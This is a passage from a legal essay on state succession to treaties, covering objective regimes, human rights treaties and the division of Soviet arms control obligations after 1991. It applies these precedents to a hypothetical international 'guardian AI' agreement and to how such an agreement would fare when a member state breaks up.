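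The practical argument for objective regimes is that some arrangements fail unless everyone respects them. A demilitarized island gives its neighbours little security if its next owner may fortify it, and a canal is not open to the world if any new state along its banks can close it. States also plan their defences and trade around these arrangements, often at great expense, and may have given up other protections in return.

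The objection is that the theory lets a few states make law for others that have not consented. Calling a treaty a settlement in the general interest does not mean they consented to it. Someone also has to decide what the general interest is, and in the nineteenth century the great powers usually did, often for territories whose people they had not consulted.

The record of such settlements, as the Commission collected it, is mixed.

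| Settlement | New sovereign | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Congress of Vienna, 1815: fortresses on the French border | Belgium, after it left the Netherlands | Four powers held Belgium to the old obligations; Belgium questioned them, but later accepted them for some of the fortresses |
| Congress of Vienna, 1815: neutral status for part of Savoy | France, from 1860 | France accepted the obligation, which lasted until after the First World War |
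| Berlin Act, 1885: free navigation on the Congo | The independent states along the river | They generally took the view that the regime had lapsed when they became independent |
| Berlin Act, 1885: free navigation on the Niger | The independent states along the river | They replaced it with their own convention in 1963 |

The European cases support the theory better than the African ones, but they also involved strong pressure or prior consent. Belgium was a small new state facing four great powers, and France had taken part in the Vienna settlement before it acquired Savoy.

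The Commission considered objective regimes in 1964 while preparing the 1969 Convention, and declined to accept that a treaty could create one by its own force. It thought this status arises when states carry out the treaty and a customary rule develops from their practice. On this view, ships of every country may use the Suez Canal because free passage became general practice, not only because a group of states promised it in 1888. This answers part of the objection, since the duty depends on wide acceptance and not just on the will of the original parties. It also means that a new treaty cannot give a place this status on the day it enters into force.

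A successor state differs from other outsiders because the treaty applied to its territory before independence. The Commission thought that such a state could not simply plead that it was a stranger to the agreement. It therefore adopted a special rule for successors in Article 12(2), even though it had rejected a general rule for all states. For example, the new owner of demilitarized land could not deny that the demilitarization treaty bound it, although a state on another continent that never joined the treaty still could.

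The states with the most at stake in Åland have relied on explicit promises as well as the theory. After the jurists' opinion, Finland promised to keep the islands demilitarized in the 1921 convention, the 1940 treaty with the Soviet Union and the 1947 peace treaty, and in 1992 it and Russia confirmed the 1940 treaty. The Soviet Union, which had not signed the 1921 convention, had wanted its own commitment from Finland.

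## Human rights treaties and protection owed to a population

The League's jurists held Finland to the ban on fortifying Åland because the ban concerned the islands. Some lawyers argue that human rights treaties also pass to new states automatically, because the rights belong to the people who live on the territory, whichever state governs them.

The argument answers the objection that the new state never consented. A new government can fairly raise that objection to a trade treaty, which is a bargain between governments, but a treaty against torture protects prisoners from their own state. Prisoners who had that protection under the old state have done nothing to lose it when a new state takes over.

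### General Comment 26

The best-known official statement of this argument arose from a dispute about withdrawal. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights ("the Covenant"), a 1966 UN treaty, protects rights such as those to life, a fair trial and free expression. In August 1997, a few days after a UN resolution on its human rights record, North Korea notified the UN that it was withdrawing from the Covenant.

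Later that year the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, replied in *General Comment 26 (61)* that no party may leave it. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and the Committee thought the omission was deliberate because the drafters had let states withdraw from an optional procedure for complaints between states and from the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty negotiated at the same time.

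On succession, the Committee wrote that the Covenant's rights belong to the people living in a party's territory. It said that once people have the Covenant's protection, that protection "devolves with territory and continues to belong to them", even if the government changes or the state breaks up.

General comments carry weight as interpretations, but they do not bind states. North Korea was the same state throughout, so the Committee did not need the passage on succession to respond to it. But the Committee had already taken the same position in the spring of 1993, while the successors of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia were working out which treaties they were party to.

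Under the comment, a new state would inherit the Covenant without being asked and could never leave it. O'Connell's proposal for automatic continuity had relied on withdrawal clauses to protect the new state's freedom. The Committee ruled out withdrawal, presumably because a government that wants to escape a human rights treaty may be the one its people most need protection from.

### How the Court avoided the question in the Bosnia case

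Bosnia and Herzegovina sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia in March 1993 under the Genocide Convention of 1948, which lets its parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Socialist Yugoslavia had ratified the Convention in 1950. Bosnia became independent on 6 March 1992 but did not notify the UN of its succession until 29 December.

The dates mattered because much of the killing happened in those months. Bosnia argued that the Genocide Convention was a human rights treaty and had therefore bound it automatically from independence. Yugoslavia denied that automatic succession existed. It argued that Bosnia's notice could count only as an accession, which would have taken effect on 29 March 1993, and that the Court could not rule on earlier events.

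In its ruling on Yugoslavia's preliminary objections, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that it could hear the case without deciding whether Bosnia had joined the Genocide Convention automatically or through its notice of succession. Either way, Bosnia was a party when it filed its claim on 20 March 1993. Even if the notice was an accession, the claim was nine days early, and Bosnia could have filed it again. The Court could also consider everything since the conflict began, because the Convention had no clause limiting the Court's jurisdiction in time and neither state had made a reservation to that effect.

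Bosnia got the practical benefit of automatic succession, although the Court expressly left open whether the principle applied to certain kinds of treaty. The Court could leave that question open only because Bosnia wanted to be a party. If another state had tried to hold an unwilling Bosnia to the Convention, the Court could hardly have avoided deciding it.

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen's answer also depends on a willing successor. According to Craven, Shahabuddeen read the Convention as containing an implied promise by every existing party to treat successor states as having continued the old state's membership from the day of independence. The successor becomes bound by choosing to regard itself as a party. For a state like Bosnia, this removes the gap between independence and that choice, but it can't be used to bind a state that refuses.

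### Weeramantry's reasons and their limits

Judge Christopher Weeramantry agreed with the result but thought the Court should have dealt with automatic succession. In the *Separate Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996), he accepted the clean slate principle as the starting point, so anyone seeking an exception must show that it would not impair the new state's sovereignty.

Weeramantry gave ten reasons why the Genocide Convention qualifies, several of which concern the kind of agreement it is. As the Court had observed in a 1951 advisory opinion, its parties exchange no advantages with each other and have only a common interest in preventing genocide. Weeramantry added that the state gives up nothing by recognizing these rights, since people already have them by virtue of being human. The clean slate principle protects a new state from deals its predecessor made for the benefit of outsiders,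 whereas the Convention benefits the state's own people.

Weeramantry's most forceful reason for automatic succession was that, without it, people would lose their treaty protection against genocide while their state was falling apart, which is when they need it most. The old state could even prolong the gap by refusing to recognize the breakaway state while attacking its population. He quoted the British jurist Wilfred Jenks, who had argued that continuity avoided "a legal vacuum" and did not perpetuate "the dead hand of the past".

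Another of Weeramantry's reasons, that the ban on genocide is also customary law, is weaker than it seems. Customary law binds a new state anyway, so the population keeps that protection even if the treaty lapses. The treaty mainly adds procedures, above all the clause that lets one party sue another in the International Court of Justice. Weeramantry considered that clause vital because governments are usually involved in genocide and national courts seldom deal with it well. But a duty to answer claims in court is a burden on the state, and the International Law Commission had classed it as purely contractual.

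Weeramantry warned against drawing the exceptions to the clean slate principle too widely, and thought that some human rights treaties, especially economic ones, might impose real costs. He had no doubt that the conventions against genocide and torture pass automatically to a successor state, but left open whether every human rights treaty does. He also suggested that human rights might vest in people in a similar way to rights over land granted by treaty, which lawyers have long treated as irrevocable, though he did not rest his conclusion on this analogy.

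### The Čelebići appeal

Five years later, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the rule outright. Hazim Delić had been deputy commander of the Čelebići prison camp, where the Bosnian authorities held Serb detainees in 1992. The tribunal convicted him of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. On appeal, he argued that Bosnia had not joined the conventions until 31 December 1992, after the crimes.

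The ICTY's appeal judges (2001) replied that Delić had confused accession with succession. Bosnia had sent a notification of succession, and Switzerland, as depositary, had dated Bosnia's membership from independence. Article 23 of the 1978 Convention suspends a treaty's operation until the new state gives notice, but the judges held that this suspension did not apply to universal treaties that express fundamental human rights. They ruled that a successor state is automatically bound by such treaties, without having to confirm them. They also held that the Geneva Conventions were customary law.

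This is the strongest judicial statement in favour of automatic succession, but the reasoning behind it is weaker than its wording suggests. If the relevant rules were customary in 1992, they applied to Delić whether or not Bosnia was bound by treaty, so the judges could have dismissed his argument on that ground alone. They relied mostly on statements by UN human rights bodies, including the Committee's General Comment 26, and on Weeramantry's opinion. They also noted that Bosnia had recognized the principle before the International Court, but Bosnia was arguing in its own interest there.

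The state practice they cited gives their argument little support either. They cited Tanganyika's 1961 declaration and those that followed it as evidence that the relevant parts of the 1978 Convention were customary, although the governments that made them had insisted on choosing which inherited treaties to keep.

Some evidence does support automatic succession. According to Weeramantry, the Soviet delegate at the 1977 UN conference cited a letter in which the International Committee of the Red Cross reported that no state had ever claimed to be released from the Geneva Conventions. But this fits equally well with new governments that were content to accept the conventions, or saw no advantage in openly rejecting them.

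### What Kamminga and Rasulov looked at

The international lawyer Menno Kamminga argued in 1996 that a rule of automatic succession to human rights treaties was emerging. Akbar Rasulov concluded in *Revisiting State Succession to Humanitarian Treaties* (2003) that practice did not support such a rule. They disagreed partly because they relied on different evidence.

Kamminga gave considerable weight to the institutions that run the treaties. In a later chapter, *Impact on State Succession in Respect of Treaties*, he examined the European Convention on Human Rights and the Covenant, and found "ample support" for automatic succession in how the European system handled Czechoslovakia's dissolution. The example is a good one because only members of the Council of Europe can join the European Convention. Czechoslovakia's membership ended with the country, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia did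 not become members until the end of June 1993. The Council nevertheless treated both as parties to the Convention from 1 January, so their people had no gap in protection. The Council had been less accommodating to Malawi in 1968, though Malawi, unlike the two European states, did not want to be bound.

Rasulov found that successor states had not consistently carried on with humanitarian treaties without a break. The states' views of what the law required were strongly against automatic succession, and even the human rights bodies seemed to waver.

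The UN Commission on Human Rights, a political body of governments, wavered on whether successor states were automatically bound by human rights treaties. In 1993 and 1994 it urged them to confirm that they "continued to be bound". This wording implied that they were bound already, but the Commission would have had less need to ask for confirmation if it had been sure. In September 1994 the heads of the UN's treaty-monitoring committees maintained more bluntly that successors were bound from independence, whatever they declared.

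Rasulov has the stronger argument about existing law. Expert committees cannot create customary law by repeating a proposition that the states concerned do not accept. His conclusion is also more credible because it went against his own preference. He thought automatic succession had enough legitimacy to become law, partly because of the idea that people acquire rights a later government cannot take away. He wanted depositaries and monitoring bodies to press harder for it.

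### Kazakhstan and the Covenant

Kazakhstan is a useful test because it took no action on the Covenant for years after independence. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1973, and it took effect in 1976. When Kazakhstan became independent in December 1991, its people had been formally entitled to Covenant rights for fifteen years, however little the Soviet authorities respected them.

If the Human Rights Committee was right, the people of Kazakhstan never lost their rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Kazakhstan had also joined other former Soviet republics in a general promise to honour Soviet treaties, but it sent no notification of succession to the Covenant. Instead, it signed the treaty in December 2003 and ratified it in January 2006, as a state does when it joins for the first time.

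For those fourteen years, the Committee maintained that people in Kazakhstan were still entitled to the Covenant's guarantees, even without a declaration from their government. The UN did not list Kazakhstan as a party, which is normal for a successor that has sent no notification, according to *State Succession in Respect of Treaties and Notifications* (Hêche, 2019). The government did not act as a party either, and reported to the Committee on its performance only after it had ratified.

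Other former Soviet republics did much the same, but sooner. Leaving aside Russia, the Baltic states, and Belarus and Ukraine, which were already parties in their own right, they all joined the Covenant as new members. The Czech Republic, Slovakia and the former Yugoslav republics notified succession instead. The states thus divided according to the federation they had left, and each group treated the Covenant much as it treated its other multilateral treaties. Kazakhstan had joined the convention on diplomatic relations in 1994, twelve years before the Covenant. A government that considered itself specially bound by human rights treaties would probably not have waited longer to join the Covenant.

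Kazakhstan eventually chose a procedure that made sense only if it was not yet a party to the Covenant. This is stronger evidence against automatic succession than its fourteen years of ignoring the treaty. A supporter of automatic succession can correctly answer that states often break obligations, so neglect alone does not prove that the treaty was never binding.

Britain ratified the Covenant in 1976 and extended it to Hong Kong, and *State Succession to Human Rights Treaties* (2008) records that Britain submitted four periodic reports on the colony to the Committee. The Covenant continued to apply in Hong Kong after the 1997 handover, although China has never ratified it. But China had promised this in its 1984 declaration with Britain, so the case does not show whether protection would have stayed with the territory without a promise.

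### Would the argument cover a guardian AI?

A guardian agreement would also exist for people's benefit, so its supporters could similarly argue that the province's inhabitants, who were protected from catastrophe while they belonged to the parent state, should not lose that protection when the province becomes independent. No court has considered anything like this, so the answer has to come from the reasons behind the human rights cases, some of which apply to a guardian agreement better than others.

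The concern about gaps in protection is the human rights argument that applies best to a guardian AI. If a state's break-up is a dangerous time to lose protection against genocide, it could also be a dangerous time to lose protection against a rival AI system. But this danger justifies keeping the old arrangement only until the new state has had time to decide whether to remain bound by it.

Weeramantry's claim that the treaty imposes no burden would fit a guardian agreement much less well. A human rights treaty does restrict the state, and the Genocide Convention also requires it to prevent and punish crimes by private people, so restriction alone does not rule the argument out. But no state or person was ever entitled to commit genocide, so the Convention takes away no legitimate freedom. Without a guardian agreement, building an advanced AI system might be lawful, and the province's people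 might have good reasons to want such a system. Under the agreement, they would inherit the loss of that freedom along with the protection.

A guardian agreement would also differ from a human rights treaty in whom it protects. A new state that keeps a ban on torture protects its own prisoners, while one that keeps a ban on dangerous AI protects the whole world, of which its own people are a small share. The other parties would be the most eager to enforce the AI ban, partly for their own security. Weeramantry contrasted human rights treaties with agreements about states' economic and security interests, and stressed that human rights treaties give other states no rights against the new one. A guardian agreement would give the other parties such rights.

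An individual in the province might still try to rely on the right to life. The Human Rights Committee wrote in 2018 that states should address general conditions in society that may threaten life, and a serious risk from AI could be one of them. On that reading, the province would have to take reasonable precautions, but it could choose which ones and would not have to accept the authority of a particular system just because its predecessor had.

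The parts of a guardian agreement that closely resemble human rights would have a stronger claim to pass automatically. These could include a right for individuals to challenge the guardian's decisions, or limits on how closely it could monitor them. The ban on rival systems and the duty to accept the guardian would need some other legal basis. The inhabitants' inherited rights could also count against the agreement. If enforcing it required constant surveillance of private computers, people in the province could invoke the Covenant's protection of privacy against their own government for cooperating.

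## Nuclear arms control after the Soviet Union dissolved

A guardian agreement would resemble an arms control treaty more than a human rights treaty in that its parties would accept limits on a dangerous technology in return for the same limits on others. The closest precedent is the breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent two decades making treaties on nuclear weapons, and the breakup left such weapons on the territory of four new or restored states.

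Bunn and Rhinelander, in *The Arms Control Obligations of the Former Soviet Union* (1993), estimate that the Soviet Union had at least 27,000 deployed nuclear weapons at the end of 1991. By the time they wrote, Russia had all of the short-range weapons and more than 70 percent of the long-range ones. About 15 percent of the long-range weapons were in Ukraine, about 13 percent in Kazakhstan and less than 1 percent in Belarus. Ukraine would have been the world's third-largest nuclear power if it had controlled the weapons on its territory.

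Russia, as the continuing state, asked other governments in January 1992 to consider it the party to all Soviet treaties. But Bunn and Rhinelander pointed out that if Russia alone had inherited the arms control treaties, the other republics would not have had to observe them. They argued for applying the continuity rule to every republic except the Baltic states, since the others had not been colonies, and Belarus and Ukraine had even been founding members of the UN.

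In a Justice Department memorandum, *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, Yoo and Delahunty (2001) explain that the United States generally assumed that Soviet treaty rights and obligations had passed to the successor states. For arms control, however, it decided to proceed "on a case-by-case basis".

| Treaty | What it limited | Former Soviet states that took part | How governments settled the succession |
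|---|---|---|---|
| START, signed 1991 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | A new protocol that all five parties ratified |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Russia as a nuclear power, the others without nuclear weapons | Russia continued; the others joined as new parties |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons | Eight states with territory west of the Urals | An agreement dividing the Soviet quota |
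| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Mainly Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Practice in the treaty's commission |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The same four signed a memorandum | The memorandum never took effect |

### Recognition in exchange for promises

Other governments could offer or withhold recognition before the new states had signed anything. On 16 December 1991 the foreign ministers of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted guidelines for recognizing new states in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The text, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 17 December 1991* (1991), required a new state to accept "all relevant commitments with regard to disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation". The state also had to respect existing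 borders, guarantee minority rights and commit to settling questions of state succession by agreement, if necessary through arbitration.

The condition made it less important to decide what the new states had inherited. If international law already bound them to the Soviet treaties, accepting the commitments would confirm this, and if not, it would at least give other governments a promise to cite. However, the guidelines did not list the "relevant" commitments, so a new state could accept them all without knowing exactly what it would have to do.

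Asking for such a promise went beyond the usual test for statehood. The Council of Europe report on state practice describes a growing preference for the view that a state exists once it meets that test, whether or not others recognize it. On that view, the Community could not stop Ukraine from being a state, but it could delay diplomatic relations and much that came with them.

The condition was also less strict in practice than its wording suggests. In January 1992 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the disarmament commitments were among the "factors relevant to the process of recognition" (Hansard, 1992). He said the foreign secretary had just stressed the importance of non-proliferation in meetings with his counterparts in Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Russia.

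The United States used recognition in much the same way. On 25 December 1991 President George H. W. Bush recognized Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, among others, and said they had made specific commitments to the United States. He recognized six more republics but put off diplomatic relations until they had made satisfactory commitments on security and democracy.

Governments can use initial recognition as leverage only once. Most Western governments had recognized Ukraine by early 1992, when it still had well over a thousand strategic warheads on its territory. Recognition had helped obtain promises, but getting the weapons removed took three more years of bargaining. The parties to a guardian agreement could likewise make recognition of a breakaway province conditional on accepting the agreement. They would probably do better to ask for specific actions before recognizing the province,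 such as opening data centres to inspectors, because they would have less to offer afterwards.

### START and the Lisbon Protocol

Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991, but neither country had ratified it when the Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Article 34 of the 1978 Convention continues only treaties that are in force on the date of succession, so even a government that fully accepted automatic continuity could have said that it inherited no obligations under START.

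The United States and the four states with nuclear weapons on their territory therefore made a new agreement in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. The US State Department's *Lisbon Protocol* gives its terms:

- Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would assume the Soviet Union's obligations as its successor states "in connection with the Treaty".
- References to the Soviet Union would mean those four states, and its "national territory" would mean their combined territories.
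- The four would arrange among themselves how to keep within the treaty's limits, allow inspections throughout their territories and divide the costs.
- Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".
- Each of the five states would ratify START and the protocol under its own constitution, and START would enter into force only when the last of the four had exchanged ratifications with the United States.

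The last term let any successor state delay the whole treaty. It also shows that the United States wanted each state's own consent.

The leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent Bush letters that went further than START. Belarus promised to eliminate all strategic weapons on its territory within seven years, and Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on theirs. They could not have inherited these duties from the Soviet Union, which had agreed under START to reduce its arsenal but had never agreed to abolish it or to clear any particular republic of weapons.

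Belarus made its promise conditional on Russia's willingness to take the weapons. President Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine based his promise on declarations by Ukraine's parliament in 1990 and 1991, and did not suggest that Soviet commitments required it. He also claimed a right to control the "non-use" of the weapons on Ukrainian soil and said Ukraine would take its security interests into account.

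START's implementing commission afterwards had five members. The Federation of American Scientists' *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* calls the governments of all five states "the Parties", although the treaty's title still mentions only two.

### Why the new states could not simply inherit the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five states that had developed nuclear weapons by 1967, including the Soviet Union, to keep them, and every other party promises not to acquire any. A state that inherited the Soviet Union's membership would therefore also have inherited its permission to have nuclear weapons.

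Müllerson (2001), in *The ABM Treaty*, notes that under the succession principles used when the Soviet Union dissolved, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine could all have become nuclear powers, which would have defeated the Non-Proliferation Treaty's purpose of limiting the number of such powers. The 1978 Convention has an exception for such cases, but it would only have stopped the three states from inheriting the Soviet position. They would then have been outside the treaty with nuclear weapons on their soil, and only their own consent could have made them the non-nuclear parties other governments wanted them to be.

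A guardian agreement could have the same problem if it gave some states special powers, such as custody of the system's hardware or a veto over its instructions. If one of those states broke up, automatic continuity might give each successor a veto, while excluding the successors might leave hardware in a country with no obligations under the agreement. The drafters could avoid both results by specifying which successor would take over the special role and what the others would have to do.

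### What Ukraine bargained for

Belarus and Kazakhstan accepted the arrangement fairly quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1995), Belarus's parliament approved START in February 1993, and Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that July. Kazakhstan approved START in 1992 and joined the NPT in February 1994. Russia's parliament approved START in November 1992, but barred the exchange of ratifications until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all joined the NPT. Ukraine could therefore delay START by not joining.

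By December 1992, American intelligence thought Ukraine was as likely as not to keep its nuclear weapons, according to a newspaper report that Bunn and Rhinelander cite. Ukraine had several reasons to wait. It feared Russia, where some politicians claimed Crimea, and it could not easily pay to dismantle missiles and silos. It also claimed to own the weapons as part of its share of Soviet property, and the uranium in the warheads was valuable as reactor fuel.

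In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved START with conditions. It declared that the Lisbon promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind Ukraine, and it agreed to eliminate only 36 percent of the missiles and bombers and 42 percent of the warheads. It also asked for compensation and security guarantees. The United States and Russia would not accept ratification on those terms.

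The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached a deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations. The United States would help pay for the fuel and the dismantling. It already had a programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The United States, Russia and Britain would also give Ukraine security assurances once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

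Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions on START in February 1994 and approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November. On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, Ukraine formally joined the treaty and received the assurances. START entered into force the same day. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and to refrain from using force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia broke its commitments when it seized Crimea in 2014 and when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

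Ukraine's bargaining position was weaker than one might expect from the number of weapons on its territory, because Moscow retained control of the launch codes. But Ukraine could still refuse to let the weapons leave, and that was enough to obtain fuel, money and assurances. A future state asked to give up a powerful AI system would probably study this case and might well ask for a commitment that is harder to break than an assurance.

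### How eight states divided one quota of tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Like START, it had not entered into force when the Soviet Union dissolved. On 15 May 1992, in Tashkent, eight former Soviet republics divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) lists them as Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine. The treaty's other members accepted the division in Oslo the following month.

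The Soviet Union had been allowed 13,150 tanks. Russia took 6,400 of these, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800, and four smaller republics shared the remaining 870. Only a small part of Kazakhstan was inside the treaty area and, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, it had none of the weapons limited by the treaty there.

Automatic continuity could not have produced these figures, because Article 34 has no method for dividing a numerical limit. If each of the eight states had inherited the full Soviet allowance, together they could have kept more than 105,000 tanks. Somebody had to negotiate the shares, even if all eight accepted that the treaty bound them. If a guardian agreement capped each country's computing power, its parties would likewise have to negotiate how to divide a member's cap whenever that member broke up.

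### The missile ban that continued through practice

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was easier to continue because the two sides had already destroyed the missiles it covered by mid-1991. That left inspections, which ran until 2001, and a permanent ban on new missiles of the same kind.

Six of the new states had sites that American inspectors could visit. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine participated actively in the treaty's Special Verification Commission. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one site each, agreed with the others that they would not attend its meetings or carry out inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States Senate did not ask to review the arrangements for this treaty or the European forces treaty, and was not given the chance.

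The new states' membership in the INF Treaty still mattered when the treaty ended. In February 2019 the United States sent notice of its withdrawal to Russia and the other successor parties. The withdrawal took effect that August, but several of the other parties did not withdraw, according to Ivanova (2026). In September, 27 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Alexander Lukashenko announced that Belarus still intended to keep to the terms the Soviet Union had agreed to.

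This case is the best evidence in the group for continuity without a formal bargain. The treaty was in force in 1991, and the new states took on its duties without a new treaty of succession. However, the commitment required little of them, because they had no intermediate-range missiles to give up and none appears to have wanted to build any.

### Did the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lapse?

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited both superpowers from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could keep two small defensive sites. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site with no more than 100 interceptors. The reasoning was that if one side built a strong defense, the other would build more missiles to get through it.

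By 1991 some Americans wanted a nationwide missile defence, and the Soviet Union's disappearance gave them a legal argument against the ABM Treaty. In February 1992, *Recognizing the Obvious, Bush Should Declare The ABM Treaty Dead* (Spring, 1992) urged the president to announce that the treaty had ended. In 1998 the Center for Security Policy, an advocacy group that favoured missile defence, circulated a legal analysis by Douglas Feith, a former Pentagon official, and George Miron, a former Justice Department lawyer. According to the University of Vermont's *Answers*, the group's director, Frank Gaffney, presented the analysis as proof that the treaty no longer bound the United States. Miron later defended the position in a law review article of about 150 pages.

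Rivkin and Casey (2000) made the same case more briefly in *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong*. They argued that a bilateral treaty ends when one of its parties ceases to exist, unless another state continues that party's legal personality and can perform all its obligations. In their view no state met either condition, because Russia had lost so much territory that it was a new state, and the Soviet missile defence network now extended across several countries. They concluded that a new agreement with Russia would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, like any other treaty.

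They also had evidence from the U.S. government's own conduct. The State Department's official treaty list still had the ABM Treaty under the Soviet Union, with a note that the United States was reviewing whether such agreements continued. President Bill Clinton had told Congress in 1999 that the new states' attendance at meetings of the treaty's commission did not settle whether they had succeeded to the treaty.

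Müllerson thought such arguments misunderstood "some elementary points of international law". The strongest objection is that nearly every government, including the American one, had accepted Russia as the same state as the Soviet Union. If so, the United States had never lost its treaty partner. Rivkin and Casey's argument required Russia to be a new state for the purposes of this treaty, although it held the Soviet seat on the Security Council without having applied to join the UN.

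Their argument about performance is harder to dismiss. The treaty required each party to place early-warning radars on the edge of its national territory, facing outward, and prohibited giving missile defence equipment to other states. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union had left two early-warning radars in Ukraine and one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. Its interceptor test range was also in Kazakhstan, and Russia was building another radar in Belarus. If Russia was the only successor, the treaty made much of the old network unlawful.

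Even so, this was more a reason to adapt the treaty than to regard it as no longer in force. The United States cared most about the ban on a nationwide defence, and Russia could still comply with it.

### The 1997 memorandum that never took effect

The Clinton administration wanted to keep the treaty and began negotiating on succession in late 1993. It first proposed opening the treaty to any former Soviet republic that wanted to join. The Defense Department preferred fewer parties, because a larger number could make the treaty harder to amend. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were interested, and they signed a memorandum with the United States on 26 September 1997.

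Under the memorandum, the four states would together have the Soviet Union's rights and obligations. They could keep one defensive site and no more than fifteen launchers at test ranges in total. Their combined outer border would count as the edge of the national territory, which would make the radars in Ukraine and Belarus lawful. A special clause allowed continued use of the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan, which were not joining, with the host country's consent.

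The memorandum solved the practical problem but started a constitutional dispute in Washington. The administration said the limits on missile defences were unchanged, so it was only implementing an existing treaty, which the president could do alone. Many in Congress replied that the memorandum gave rights and duties to new states and changed the territory the treaty covered. Some also feared that the new parties would side with Russia, leaving the United States outvoted four to one on any change it wanted.

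When the Senate approved changes to the European forces treaty, it required the president to certify, before completing ratification, that he would submit the memorandum to the Senate. Clinton agreed, but said he would wait until Russia's parliament had approved START II, a later nuclear treaty. It did so in April 2000, but Clinton still had not submitted the memorandum when he left office.

Yoo and Delahunty report that all four successor states ratified the memorandum, though Russia made its ratification conditional on American approval of related START agreements. The memorandum did not take effect because the United States never ratified it. In their own memorandum to the White House, Yoo and Delahunty left open whether the ABM Treaty had survived and called the argument that it had lapsed a serious one. They thought that if the treaty had survived, it was now a treaty with Russia alone.

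On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty under its exit clause, which required six months' notice. He did not rely on the argument that the treaty had lapsed, although Feith was by then a senior Pentagon official. The United States sent the notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The treaty ceased to be in force on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. Russia responded the next day by declaring itself no longer bound by START II. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considered this mostly symbolic because START II had never taken effect.

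A state has no need to withdraw from a treaty that has already ended, so the notice is evidence that the ABM Treaty had survived. The evidence is not conclusive, because using the exit clause delayed the administration by only six months and avoided a dispute with Russia and the Senate over state succession. For the same reason, sending the notice to four states does not prove that all four were parties.

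### Did the governments think they had a choice?

The commitments may have survived because they suited everyone who could have ended them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine saw participation in arms control as a sign of their standing as independent countries. Russia wanted them in the ABM Treaty so it could keep using the radars. The United States wanted the Soviet weapons reduced and was willing to help pay for it. Only the ABM Treaty had powerful opponents inside one of its member states, and who had succeeded to it remained unsettled for a decade.

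The other reading is that governments behaved throughout as if the commitments had to continue, and bargained only over the details. The former Soviet republics promised in December 1991 to honour Soviet treaties. All of them except the Baltic states repeated the promise for arms control at a conference in Bishkek in 1992. The European guidelines asked new states to accept existing commitments rather than negotiate new ones. The United States had a case-by-case policy but started by assuming that treaties generally continued. None of the four former republics with nuclear weapons claimed a clean slate for arms control as a whole.

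The second reading fits the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty well and probably explains why nobody proposed starting over. It explains the most important outcomes much less well. START and the European forces treaty were not in force in 1991, so no rule of automatic continuity could have bound the new states to them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the new states had to accept a different status from the Soviet Union's. When Ukraine's parliament declared in 1993 that it would keep more than half of the warheads, the other governments improved their offer and kept up the pressure rather than making a claim under the law of succession.

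The parties to a guardian agreement could expect similar bargaining if a member broke up, and it might take just as long. START took three years to enter into force after the Soviet Union dissolved. The former republics had agreed to keep the strategic weapons under a unified command, and in practice Moscow kept control of them throughout. If a powerful AI system were running in a new state's data centres, the other parties would need an equally reliable way to control it while the talks continued.

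## Customary law, peremptory rules and membership of organizations

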